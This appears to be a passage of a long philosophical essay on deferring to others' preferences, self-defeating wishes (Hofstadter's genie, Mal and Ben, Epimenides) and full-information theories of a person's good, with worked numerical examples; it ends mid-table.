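*You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with both hypothetical and real choices, of how people respond when the other person claims to have no preference. They tended to infer a hidden preference, found the decision harder and liked the other person less. They also guessed that the hidden preference was probably unlike their own, so they chose something they liked less and enjoyed it less. The people who claimed to have no preference didn't expect any of this.

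Two considerate people can end up with a meal that neither wants. Suppose the first diner would again enjoy Thai food at 4 and pizza at 0. The second would enjoy Thai food at 5 and pizza at 2, but says that he doesn't mind. She suspects that he is hiding a taste for pizza, and guesses 0 for Thai and 6 for pizza. If she gives his satisfaction a weight of 0.9, and assumes that he does the same for hers, she compares 4 for Thai with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for pizza, and orders pizza. With a weight of 0.5, she would have compared 4 with 3 and ordered Thai, which both prefer. Her wrong guess leads to the worse meal only because she gives his satisfaction so much weight. *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters* (Lanzrath and Holz, 2023), an interview with the researchers behind the six studies, reports that in one of them the effects were stronger for people whose own preferences were weaker, as this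 calculation would suggest.

The hearers' suspicion is often reasonable, given what Liu and Min found about responders. It also seems to persist between friends, because Kim and her colleagues found the same effects whether or not the other person was close. They suggest that someone may know that her partner generally likes coffee but not whether he wants it today, when he is tired or hungry. But the evidence from both papers is about small decisions, and Liu and Min say they don't know whether people would behave the same way when choosing a holiday or a house.

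### Breaking the deadlock

Liu and Min recommend the obvious remedy, which is for somebody to state a preference. This works well if the person has one, but the question has to be about each diner's own taste. In the table above, the second diner likes pizza best as food, but at *a* = 0.9 he would rather go for Thai because the first diner enjoys it so much. If he says "Thai" and she takes this as a report of his taste, she counts her own enjoyment twice. If he says "pizza" and she simply obeys, they go somewhere that neither of them prefers overall. It is better to ask what each would order if eating alone, and how much they would mind having something else. The answers give the *v* values, from which the diners can work out the rest.

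A diner who has no preference can only invent one. Suppose he says "Thai" at random. If his companion believes him and defers, she now wants Thai, and since he wants what she wants, so does he. Both get what they want, but they would have if he had said "pizza" too. He has picked a restaurant without revealing a preference, which does no harm in a true loop because neither diner had one.

A requestor can do something similar without mentioning food. In one of Liu and Min's experiments, adding "I don't like deciding!" to the invitation was usually enough to get a real answer. The remark expresses a preference about who chooses, so it can't by itself settle where to eat. It works by giving the responder a reason to stop being polite and reveal their preference, if they have one.

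Kim and her colleagues advise people who are nearly indifferent to veto an option or two, or to mention what kind of food they generally enjoy. In a poster on joint decisions, Wang (2024) reports that rejecting an unpopular option makes the decision easier, particularly in more established relationships. A veto expresses a real but small preference. If the second diner can't stand fish, the fish restaurant is no longer a fixed point, but the other thirty-nine still are.

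Some people would rather toss a coin, which works as well as any other method if each diner wants only what the other wants. But if both secretly want Thai, they will end up with pizza half the time, and with an alphabetical tie-break they would end up with it every time. A coin toss is safest after everyone has had a chance to state a preference honestly. It can also reveal a preference by accident, since a diner who is disappointed when the coin lands on pizza learns that she wanted Thai.

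When two people take turns, the outcome depends on their tastes rather than on chance. Kim and her colleagues predict that someone will find it easier to choose the film they want this weekend if their partner is going to choose next weekend, though they offer this as advice, not as a result of their studies. In the equations, taking turns means setting the weight on the other person's satisfaction to zero for one evening. The first diner then picks Thai and the second picks pizza a week later, so each has their favourite food once. At *a* = 0.9, both would rather have had Thai on both evenings, even though the split seems fair.

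A default is a choice that takes effect if nobody objects. Whether it matches what people want depends on how it was chosen. Kim and her colleagues suggest that apps could show people what their companions have ordered or rated highly before. A default based on such records reflects somebody's tastes, even if they are a little out of date, while a default of "the nearest restaurant" does not. Whoever sets an arbitrary default decides the outcome whenever the others are deadlocked. If a wisher and a genie defer to each other and the genie set the default, the result will probably be what the genie wants, such as a broken lamp.

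Finally, the diners could limit how many times they pass the question back and forth. If they agree that whoever has the question after three rounds must answer from their own taste, the limit determines whose taste decides. They get Thai if the question stops with the first diner and pizza if it stops with the second. If that person has no preference of their own, they still need to flip a coin.

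A limit works better when the diners are adjusting their scores instead of handing over the decision, but even then it has to allow enough rounds. Suppose each begins with their own enjoyment, and in every round recalculates their satisfaction using the other's latest score, with *a* = 0.9. The second diner starts out preferring pizza, 5 to 2. After one round he prefers Thai, 5.6 to 5. After two he prefers pizza again, 9.05 to 7.22, because the first diner's score now includes his enjoyment of pizza. His preference changes every round through the seventh, after which he always prefers Thai, so if they had stopped after six rounds, he would have asked for pizza.

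## Wishes that contradict themselves

Any restaurant in town would have been consistent with the two diners' wishes, but some other wishes about wishes contradict themselves, so a genie can neither grant nor refuse them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter included one in *Little Harmonic Labyrinth*, a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

Achilles rubs a lamp, and a genie offers him three wishes. He asks for a hundred wishes instead, but the genie grants only ordinary wishes, such as one for ten bottles of beer, and not meta-wishes. Achilles then wishes that the genie would tell him what a meta-wish is. The genie refuses this as a meta-meta-wish, and explains only when Achilles rephrases it as a question.

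The genie feels sorry for him and takes out a second lamp. It contains a Meta-Genie, who can lift the restriction only after asking a Meta-Meta-Genie, who has to ask the next one up, and so on without end. Each genie takes half as long as the one below, so the infinite series of requests finishes in a moment. The genies address the request to GOD, which stands for "GOD Over Djinn" and refers to all the genies above whichever one is speaking. No genie is at the top, so permission comes back down the chain without anyone having decided to give it.

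Achilles now has one "typeless" wish, which can be about any wish. While telling his friend the Tortoise his idea for the wish, he says "I wish my wish would not be granted!", and the genie takes this to be the wish. If the genie grants it, Achilles gets what he wished for, which is that the genie doesn't grant it. If the genie doesn't grant it, things are exactly as Achilles wished, so it seems that the genie has granted it. Hofstadter writes that nobody can describe what happens next, and he doesn't try to. The reasoning assumes that a wish is granted whenever its content comes true, which some philosophers would question, as we will see.

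### Sorting wishes into levels

The genie's usual rules would have prevented the trouble. Suppose wishes about beer and gardens are on level 0, wishes about those wishes are on level 1, and so on. A wish may refer only to wishes on lower levels. Achilles's wish is about itself, so it would have to be on a lower level than its own, which is impossible. The word "typeless" presumably comes from Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which kept similar circles out of logic.

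The rule also forbids many harmless wishes. A wish for a hundred wishes may be greedy, but it isn't contradictory. The rule isn't good at preventing greed either. In *meta wishes* (2022), a leprechaun complains about a woman who couldn't ask for more wishes, so she asked for ten oil lamps, each with a genie who can grant three wishes. Lamps are only objects, so the rule didn't forbid them, and she turned one wish into thirty.

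Sorting wishes into levels is less restrictive than banning delegated wishes completely, because a Meta-Genie could still help the parent choosing a birthday present. But suppose Ann has only one wish, that at least one of Bob's wishes comes true. Bob wishes for noodles, and also wishes that Ann's wish comes true. If Bob gets his noodles, Ann gets her wish, and so Bob gets his other one. These wishes are harmless, but they can't be sorted into levels, because Ann's wish would have to be on a higher level than both of Bob's, and one of Bob's would have to be on a higher level than Ann's. Kripke made a similar objection to theories that sort uses of the word "true" into levels.

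### Mal and Ben

Achilles's wish is so contrived that one might doubt whether anybody could want it. Jerzak's main example requires only malice on one side and kindness on the other. Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, and Ben most wants Mal to get what she most wants. Each of them either gets their wish or doesn't, and all four combinations are contradictory.

| Does Mal get what she most wants? | Does Ben? | Why this is impossible |
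|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Mal wanted Ben not to get what he wants, and he did, so she didn't |
| Yes | No | Ben wanted Mal to get what she wants, and she did, so he did too |
| No | Yes | Ben wanted Mal to get what she wants, and she didn't, so he didn't either |
| No | No | Mal wanted Ben not to get what he wants, and he didn't, so she did |

Let *m* stand for "Mal gets what she most wants" and *b* for "Ben gets what he most wants". Mal's desire gives *m* ↔ not-*b*, and Ben's gives *b* ↔ *m*. Together they give *b* ↔ not-*b*, so Ben gets what he most wants if and only if he doesn't.

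Neither desire is inconsistent on its own. If Ben most wanted a beer and failed to get one, Mal would have what she wants. Together, their desires are like two sentences on a page, "The sentence below is not true" and "The sentence above is true", each of which would be unremarkable if paired with an ordinary sentence. The case differs from a man who wants a third glass of wine and also wants not to drink it. He can't satisfy both desires, but we can say which one he does satisfy.

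Suppose that a spiteful genie most wants the wisher not to get what the wisher most wants. If the wisher most wants a garden, the genie can get its way by withholding it. But suppose the wisher says, "Grant whatever you most want", and sincerely wants nothing more than for the genie to get it. Then the wisher gets what they most want exactly if the genie does, while the genie gets what it most wants exactly if the wisher doesn't. This is a contradiction whatever the genie hands over, and even if it does nothing, because neither party's strongest desire is about the garden or any other gift. The contradiction depends on the wisher being sincere, because if they secretly most want the garden, the genie can withhold it as before.

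### Could anyone have these desires?

Jerzak sees three ways to avoid the contradiction. We can deny that Mal and Ben could have these desires, deny that people get what they most want if and only if it happens, or give up some part of classical logic. He recommends the third.

There is some reason to think the case is impossible, at least for a person whose only desire is for that very desire to fail. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, explains why with an account on which having a desire means being disposed to bring about some ways the world could be rather than others. A desire must then divide the possibilities into wanted and unwanted ones, and no consistent division fits a desire for its own failure. Someone might sincerely claim to have this desire, perhaps after paying a hypnotist to implant it, but they would be wrong. Achilles may therefore be unable to have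 the desire his wish expresses, even though he can state the wish.

Mal's behaviour makes it harder to deny that she wants what she seems to want. She swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. When he wants ice cream, she keeps him from having it. As Jerzak points out, someone who thought she simply wanted Ben not to have ice cream would fail to predict that she would have kept him from macaroons if he had wanted those instead.

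One could still say that Mal and Ben can each have their desire, but not at the same time. Suppose that Ben at first most wants Monika to get a job. Mal can want him not to get what he most wants without any paradox. Then Ben forgets about Monika, reflects on what a fine person Mal is, and hopes that Mal gets whatever she most wants. Either this thought fails to become a desire, or it takes away Mal's desire without changing anything else about her. Jerzak accepts that a person's surroundings can affect what they think. For example, what a patient believes about arthritis depends partly on what doctors mean by the word, because the patient defers to them about it. Nothing similar explains why Ben's warm feelings should deprive Mal of her desire.

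### Changing the principle or the logic

Jerzak applies the principle only to a person's *strongest* desire, so the case of the poisoned beer doesn't refute it. "Strongest" here means strongest in content, so that satisfying this desire would satisfy all the others too. If the way a person gets something disappoints them, their strongest desire was for something more specific.

Jerzak adds that denying the principle would not help for long, because we could rebuild the paradox with weaker notions, by asking what Mal and Ben *seem* to want and whether they *seem* to get it. A paradox that returns in a new form after somebody has solved the old one is called a revenge paradox. Jerzak thinks that the weaker the notions are, the harder it is to explain why the corresponding principle should fail. This argument is less convincing than his reply about the beer. Things often happen without seeming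 to, so when what Ben seems to want happens, it isn't obvious that he seems to get it.

If the desires are possible and the principle is true, we have to revise the logic. Jerzak proposes that it is indeterminate whether Mal gets what she most wants, and whether Ben does. It remains true that Mal does if and only if Ben doesn't, and that Ben does if and only if Mal does. On this view, it is a mistake to suppose that Mal gets what she wants, derive a contradiction and conclude that she doesn't, because this form of argument is reliable only for claims that are determinately true or false. The theory, which follows the logician Hartry Field, also restricts the rule that lets us prove "if P, then Q" by supposing P and deriving Q. Restricting these rules is a serious drawback, since mathematicians and everyone else use them constantly.

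Jerzak thinks the change is worth its drawbacks because it also solves the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." Defenders of classical logic have to give up a different principle for each paradox. For the liar, they give up the principle that a sentence such as "Beer is red" is true if and only if beer is red. For Mal and Ben, they give up the principle about getting what one most wants. These principles are different: if "beer" had meant what "red wine" means, "Beer is red" would have been true, but a person who wants red wine would not have wanted a beer. Jerzak tentatively suggests that Mal and Ben could even be cats, which have desires but no language.

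The best reply comes from a discussion nine years earlier. *The liar paradox and desire* (Pruss 2009) describes the same situation with two people called Malefa and Bonnie. A reader, Heath White, suggested that paradoxical desires have no content. He compared them to the state of someone who hears a prankster solemnly announce that toves are slithy and comes to want it to be true. Pruss replied that a desire normally helps explain what a person does and can be satisfied by something. The paradox may show that a state of mind can have the first feature without the second.

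This answers much of Jerzak's objection. Ben's warm feelings remove nothing from Mal's mind, and she continues to swat things away from him, but nothing would count any longer as her getting what she wants. This view preserves classical logic, but it has the drawback that people can't always tell by introspection whether their desires have content.

The reply also leaves open whose desire is empty. If Mal's is, she can't get what she wants, so Ben doesn't get what he wants either. If Ben's is, he doesn't get what he wants, so Mal does. Pruss mentions the argument in Plato's *Gorgias* that a tyrant doesn't really desire his enemies' deaths, because he really wants happiness. This might be a reason to think the malicious desire is the empty one, but Pruss is uncomfortable about using a paradox to support such a substantial claim. Without that claim, the choice seems arbitrary, whereas Jerzak's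 theory treats Mal and Ben alike.

But his theory faces a revenge problem as well. Suppose Mal most wants Ben's desire to be either unsatisfied or indeterminate. If Ben's desire is indeterminate, Mal gets what she wants, so Ben does too, and his desire isn't indeterminate after all. A follower of Field will refuse to call this desire simply indeterminate and will instead appeal to a series of ever stronger notions of determinacy, which looks a little like the tower of genies. Neither side has a decisive advantage. The deferential wisher does equally badly on both views, since the genie has no outcome to aim for.

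### Wanting one's life to go badly

One person's desires can produce a similar contradiction under some theories of what makes a life go well. According to a simple version of *desire-satisfactionism*, a person's life goes better whenever they get something they want, and worse whenever they don't, by an amount equal to the strength of the desire. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. The first, with a strength of 5, is for an apple, which he doesn't get. The second, with a strength of 10, is for his life to go badly.

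If he gets this second thing, his life has a total value of −5 + 10 = +5, so it goes well and he doesn't get what he wanted. If he doesn't get it, the total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly, as he wanted, and he does get it.

A kind genie might try giving him the apple, but the totals would then be +15 and −5, and the contradiction would remain. In general, if Epimenides's other desires contribute *r*, the contradiction arises whenever *r* is at least −10 but less than 10. If *r* is below −10, his life goes badly even with the extra 10 points, so he gets the bad life he wanted. If *r* is 10 or more, his life doesn't go badly even after he loses 10 points, so he doesn't get the bad life he wanted. Giving him an apple would therefore remove the contradiction only if he wanted the apple at least as much as a bad life.

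Bradley considers several repairs. One is to count only desires that aren't about other desires, which repeats the genie's ban on meta-wishes. But a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, and succeeds, seems better off for it. Another is to exclude desires about one's life as a whole, but the paradox can arise without them. Suppose someone lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday they want Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday they want Tuesday to have gone well. Tuesday then goes well exactly if it doesn't, which is the same contradiction as in Mal and Ben's case, with Tuesday in the role of Mal.

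A defender of the theory might say that a desire for a bad life isn't worthy of being counted. Bradley replies with the example of Jeff, who has done terrible things and wants his life to go badly because justice requires it, which may be to his credit. Heathwood had defended the theory differently, by pointing out that a paradox can arise without it, since a person could want more frustration than satisfaction overall. If everyone has to solve that problem, the theory has no special difficulty. Bradley answers that wanting one's *life* to go badly is paradoxical only if we already believe that life goes well to the extent that we get what we want. He concedes that a defender might accept this result and say that a person with a mediocre life sometimes can't want a bad one.

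Other theories have the same problem if they make welfare depend on whether a person's attitudes match the world. If true beliefs improve a life, someone with a middling life can create a paradox by believing that it is going badly. A theory on which only pleasure counts avoids this, but it implies that a life of pleasant illusions in a machine could be excellent.

### Getting what one wants to a degree

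Skow tries to keep both the theory and the desire by allowing people to get what they want *partly*. Suppose that lives range from −40 to +40. At −40 Epimenides's desire for a bad life is completely satisfied, at +40 it is completely frustrated, and in between it changes evenly. If *w* is how well his life goes, the degree of satisfaction is −*w*/40. With no apple, we have

*w* = −5 + 10 × (−*w*/40)

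and so *w* = −4. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds one point to the −5. His life goes badly, but a little less badly than it would have done without this desire.

The change can be uneven. As *w* rises, the right-hand side of the equation falls, and if it falls without jumping, the two sides must be equal at some value of *w*. If the desire goes from complete satisfaction at −1 to complete frustration at +1, and stays constant beyond those points, the answer is about −0.45.

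If the desire switches from complete satisfaction to complete frustration at exactly 0, there is no answer. Skow therefore has to say that nobody can have such a desire. He argues that we can't tell by reflection exactly how the satisfaction of our desires varies. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer may well have got part of what he wanted. Skow may be right about desires, but a wish can have a sharp cut-off even if no desire does. Epimenides could tell the genie that any life below zero counts as granting his wish and that nothing else does. If success added 10 points and failure subtracted 10, the totals would again be +5 and −15.

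Degrees can also help with the spiteful genie. Let *v* and *u* again stand for enjoyment and overall satisfaction. Suppose the wisher adds the genie's satisfaction at full weight, and the genie subtracts the wisher's at full weight:

*u*(wisher) = *v*(wisher) + *u*(genie)

*u*(genie) = *v*(genie) − *u*(wisher)

The solution is *u*(wisher) = (*v*(wisher) + *v*(genie))/2 and *u*(genie) = (*v*(genie) − *v*(wisher))/2. With spite on one side there is always exactly one solution, whereas the two diners' scores grew without limit when they gave each other full weight. The scores from the earlier table give the wisher 5.5 for the garden, 4 for the gold and 5 for the broken lamp, and give the genie −4.5, −2 and 5. The wisher and the genie still want different things, but there is no contradiction. If neither has any tastes of their own, every score is zero, and the genie has no reason to prefer one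 outcome to another.

This doesn't resolve the case of Mal and Ben as Jerzak describes it, unless it makes sense for Ben to *partly* get what he most wants. Skow suspects that only some desires allow for degrees, but has no general rule for telling which ones do.

### Wishes that are only irrational

A wish can be peculiar without being contradictory. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something wrong with believing "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. *A Moorean paradox of desire* (2012) proposes two counterparts for desire. One is wanting to have a particular desire that is frustrated, and the other is wanting something to happen while being indifferent to it.

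A genie could grant both wishes. It could make the wisher long for a garden and never provide one, or provide a garden and make the wisher indifferent to gardens. According to *A Moorean paradox of desire*, the fault lies in the person who has such a desire. Just as believers should avoid falsehood and ignorance, people who want things should avoid frustration and indifference, and these desires aim at those failings. Surprisingly, it follows that one can't rationally desire something one believes to be unobtainable. The same argument may not apply to *wishing*, since it seems reasonable to wish that the past had been different even if it would be irrational to desire it.

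Such desires may not always be irrational. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but does not want to take it. That seems sensible enough, although he wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients. If he asked a genie for the craving alone, the genie could easily understand him.

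### No answer and too many answers

Suppose Epimenides instead wants, with a strength of 10, his life to go *well*. He still has no apple. If he gets what he wants, his life totals +5 and goes well, which is consistent with his getting it. If he doesn't, his life totals −15 and goes badly, which is consistent with his not getting it. The totals are the same as before, but now both are possible, just as "This sentence is true" can be either true or false without contradiction.

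Degrees of satisfaction don't always determine a single answer. If satisfaction rises evenly from complete frustration at −40 to complete satisfaction at +40, there is one answer, about −6.7. If it rises from −1 to +1 instead, there are three: +5, −15 and about 0.56. Skow considers someone whose only desire is to be well off, and doesn't think a theory of welfare has to assign this person a definite level; there may be no fact about how well off they are.

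A coin toss can choose between several consistent answers, as it could for the diners, but Achilles's wish has no consistent answer. Somebody would have to reword the wish or want something else. At least Achilles's genie can't take advantage of him by choosing the answer it prefers. A genie with a grudge against the Epimenides who wants to live well can leave him at −15, because that outcome is also consistent.

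## Asking what a wiser self would wish

Epimenides might stop wanting a bad life if he knew more and thought more clearly. Skow points out that the paradox may therefore not arise for theories that count only the desires a person would have under those conditions. But this depends on the desire going away, and Jeff, who thinks justice requires his life to go badly, might want a bad life even more after careful reflection.

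A wisher can ask for the same improvement by saying "Grant what I should wish for", meaning "what I would wish for if I knew more and reasoned better". This wish would have got Fred his diamond. Unlike lending the genie one's values, it also allows for the possibility that better reasoning could change those values. A wisher who wants a garden only to spite a neighbour might, on reflection, no longer want to spite them.

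Theories that define a person's good in roughly this way are called *full-information theories*. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early version, on which a person's good is what they would want now if they could foresee and vividly imagine the results of everything they might do. Sobel (2009) describes a woman in *Subjectivism and Idealization* to show why actual desires are not enough. She desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. Loeb (1995) rejects full-information theories in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* but sees the appeal of tying people's good to what motivates them. If their good had nothing to do with their motives, it would be hard to explain why they should take an interest in it.

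Heathwood prefers to count actual desires, although one of his own examples shows the appeal of counting informed ones. A smoker spends a month fighting his cravings for the sake of his health, then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment he got what he most wanted, which was not to smoke, but he would have had a better month with cigarettes. A full-information theorist can say that he might not have wanted to quit if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood thinks such theories have worse problems, and explains the case by saying the man was never genuinely attracted to not smoking.

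### The traveller's map

Suppose a traveller is lost in a forest, and a genie offers either a map or dry boots. The traveller scores getting home with wet feet at 10, getting home with dry feet at 12, and staying lost with dry feet at 2.

| Who receives the gift? | Map | Boots |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller, who doesn't know the way | 10 | 2 |
| The fully informed self, who does | 10 | 12 |

The fully informed self shares the traveller's values but already knows the way home, so it would wish for the boots. If the genie grants the traveller that wish, the traveller stays lost.

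Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. Someone tries to explain a fact by asking what would happen under a certain condition, and overlooks that the condition would change the fact. Here the fact is that the traveller needs a map, and the condition is that the traveller knows everything relevant, which removes the need. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, illustrates the same problem with the example of someone who needs to look something up in a library. A fully informed version of this person would have no reason to go.

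Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids the mistake. He imagines a fully informed self, free of errors in reasoning, who considers the actual person's situation. On his account, a person's good is whatever this self would want the person to want. The traveller's informed self would therefore look at the top row of the table and choose the map.

Michael Smith describes the same difference as one between an *example* and an *adviser*. We treat the improved self as an example when we do what it would do in its own situation, and as an adviser when we do what it would want us to do in ours. In Smith's illustration, a squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't resist hitting her opponent, so her rational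 self, as adviser, would want her to leave the court and calm down.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, concludes that advice has to allow for what people can do. For example, we don't advise anyone to spread their wings and fly to work. But a genie could supply wings or remove the squash player's anger, so the adviser has to know which wishes are permitted as well as the wisher's limitations. If the genie offers a map or a guide and the traveller can't read maps, the adviser should choose the guide.

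One could try to save the example model by improving the person less. Robertson notes that an adviser may be able to recognise someone's ignorance while sharing it. A traveller who knows only that they are lost, and that a map would help, would wish for the map themselves. But this does not always work. Robertson imagines Emma, whose brain makes her unable to reason soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can reason soundly even once. It seems that Emma should take the pill, yet any version of her who could work this out would have to avoid it. That version can still advise the actual Emma to take it, and if a genie is granting the wish, Emma doesn't need to understand the advice.

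Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the adviser model loses the connection between reasons and motives. The rational squash player wants the angry one to leave the court, but it doesn't follow that either of them wants to leave. Tubert replies that good advice takes account of the actual player's basic desires and abilities, so it appeals to something that could move her. A genie needs to know which outcome to bring about, and can bring it about even if the wisher has no motive to pursue it. But the wisher may still ask why they should care what the adviser wants.

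### Comparing whole lives

The adviser needs to know very little to prefer the map to the boots, but far more if the wish is for the best life the wisher could have. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no improved self could do this, and that the whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks his argument into steps, which go roughly as follows.

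1. The improved self must judge correctly how good each possible life would be for the person.
2. Some experiences contain information that nobody can get without having them, so the improved self must live each life.
3. If it lives them one after another and remembers them, its memories change the later lives.
4. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgements from within different lives may conflict, and nothing determines which is correct.
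5. So it cannot reliably rank the lives.

For example, one possible life might be that of a contented villager who has never seen a city. Someone who remembers thirty years in Tokyo can live in the village, but not as a person who has never seen a city. If they forget each life before living the other, they may judge whichever one they are living to be the best.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a single adviser could appreciate such different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that picking peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to take on the sensibilities of each, and might then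 have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

Several critics reject the second step of Sobel's argument. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argued in a doctoral thesis that one can assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Gerald Beaulieu thought that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate conflicting viewpoints. Murphy (1999) considers the opposite worry, and quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories remove help shape how we value things at all. If Sobel is right, more memory could make the adviser worse at the job. A person with one life may treasure a friendship partly because there isn't time for many others, and an adviser who remembers ten thousand lives might not understand why it matters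 so much.

Loeb raises more practical difficulties. It could take lifetimes to learn enough, and each new piece of information could change the verdict. Limiting the adviser to the science of the wisher's own day would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Gwern thinks both Loeb and Sobel judge the adviser too much by human standards, since a powerful enough mind might not have these problems. This seems right about memory and time, but such a mind would be less like the wisher's.

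Gwern's main reply is to reject the first step. Every theory of how to act has to allow for mistakes, so if fallibility were a reason to reject an adviser, it would be a reason to reject the other theories too. This reply is less persuasive if the adviser's verdict is supposed to be what makes a life better for the wisher, because it is unclear what the adviser could be mistaken about.

A reader of Gwern's summary suggested that the advisers' verdicts could determine some comparisons and leave others open. Some men are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Similarly, if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, perhaps neither life is better. Another reader compared Alice, who lives for one day and spends it reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his only day being beaten up by angry baboons. It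 is obvious which of them to create. Gwern answered that solving two easy cases doesn't solve a problem in general. That is true, but a wisher only needs to compare the lives the genie offers, and some of those comparisons are as easy as the one between Alice and Bob.

### An adviser with different feelings

Even an adviser who can compare every life may have no authority over the wisher. Norlin reports Rosati's argument for this, which we can also set out in steps.

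1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. To understand her options fully, the adviser may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
3. An adviser with these capacities may care about things that mean nothing to her.
4. So what the adviser wants for her need not be good for her.

In the example, a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser has to empathise with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and may then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

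The first step has strong intuitive support. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals completely alien to her own. But the woman may have more than one kind of goal. Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser, though this reply doesn't help if she is perfectly happy as she is.

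Norlin suggests an adviser that knows everything the woman is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Rosati herself describes ordinary good conditions for judging, in which a person is calm and has the available information. An adviser like this would be much easier to recognise as oneself, but it would be a poor guide to lives that the wisher can't yet understand.

Tubert limits the adviser differently. She distinguishes desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. Suppose someone wants to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach. If the bus doesn't go there, the adviser can drop the desire for the bus. But if they simply woke up longing for the beach, the adviser must treat the longing as part of the person's circumstances.

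This protects the wisher from a stranger's tastes, but it also protects the wisher's spite. If the wisher wants to annoy the neighbour for no further reason, Tubert's adviser has to take that desire as given. The adviser can recommend against the garden if the wisher's other desires outweigh the spite, but can't conclude that spite shouldn't count. An adviser who may revise basic desires could remove the spite, but could also remove the wisher's love of gardens.

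Railton's wording provides another safeguard, because the informed self has to want the actual person to *want* something. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't reasonably want people to have desires they couldn't rationally acquire. Its recommendations therefore can't go beyond what it could reliably convey to them. A wisher could adopt a similar rule and refuse any gift whose appeal the adviser couldn't explain. The wisher would then miss any gift whose value they could appreciate only after receiving it.

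### Many ways to become wiser

In the discussion under Gwern's summary, one reader quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why desire theorists want to improve the person at all. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if an improved self's wishes determine what is good for the wisher, we can't choose between possible improvements by asking which one leads to the right answer.

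The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has found this kind of theory attractive, but argues that it cannot provide the authoritative standard some people hope for. People have a jumble of desires, principles and habits, many of which conflict, so a genie can't just read a person's values from their brain and work out how to satisfy them. Imagining an improved self is meant to turn this jumble into a consistent set of values, but there are many ways to do that.

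Some improvements are easy to justify. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Telling Alfred this corrects a factual mistake. Another man, Denny, is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to charity could save several lives. He would give it away if he vividly imagined the people he could save. Imagining them would give his compassion more influence without correcting a factual mistake, and he could instead have imagined playing the piano more vividly. To say that only the compassionate imagining makes him wiser is already to judge what matters.

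Carlsmith thinks that even if a fully informed self had imagined everything, the order in which it did so might affect its values. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads it first might dismiss later appeals to compassion, while one who reads it last might find it silly. Even if the novel would convert the altruist whenever they read it, they would still have to decide whether the change would be an insight or a kind of brainwashing. We would expect the convert to call it an insight in either case, so the convert's opinion doesn't help the altruist decide.

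Full information might also turn a person into something very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being compares the light to happiness and to abstract jazz, admits that the machines probably aren't conscious, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost its way. Knowing that he would agree with it after the same changes doesn't help him decide, since he would also agree with the novel after reading it.

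The wisher could choose a procedure according to their present attitudes, but these may conflict too. They may want to be both more dispassionate and more sympathetic. They may also want fewer vicious desires, but it isn't obvious why a desire about their desires should automatically override the others. And if their present choice of procedure is final, they have no way to discover that it was a mistake. For example, they could choose a procedure that fixes their beliefs early and never exposes them to contrary evidence. In each case, the wisher uses some of their values to decide what counts as improving the rest.

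Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that different procedures would lead to similar results. Even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. He doubts that many of his improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can reasonably treat that as a mistake. A genie could therefore refuse any wish that nearly all the plausible improved selves reject. This is more reassuring for a wisher with few firm convictions than for one who is already sure about something, because the procedures might converge on the opposite.

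### Letting the wiser self choose

We need a procedure to produce the improved self, so we have to choose one before that self can tell us which to use. Suppose one procedure makes the wisher calmer and another gives them a more vivid imagination. We can ask each resulting self which procedure it would choose.

| The calm self chooses | The imaginative self chooses | Procedures that approve themselves |
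|---|---|---|
| Calm | Imagination | Both |
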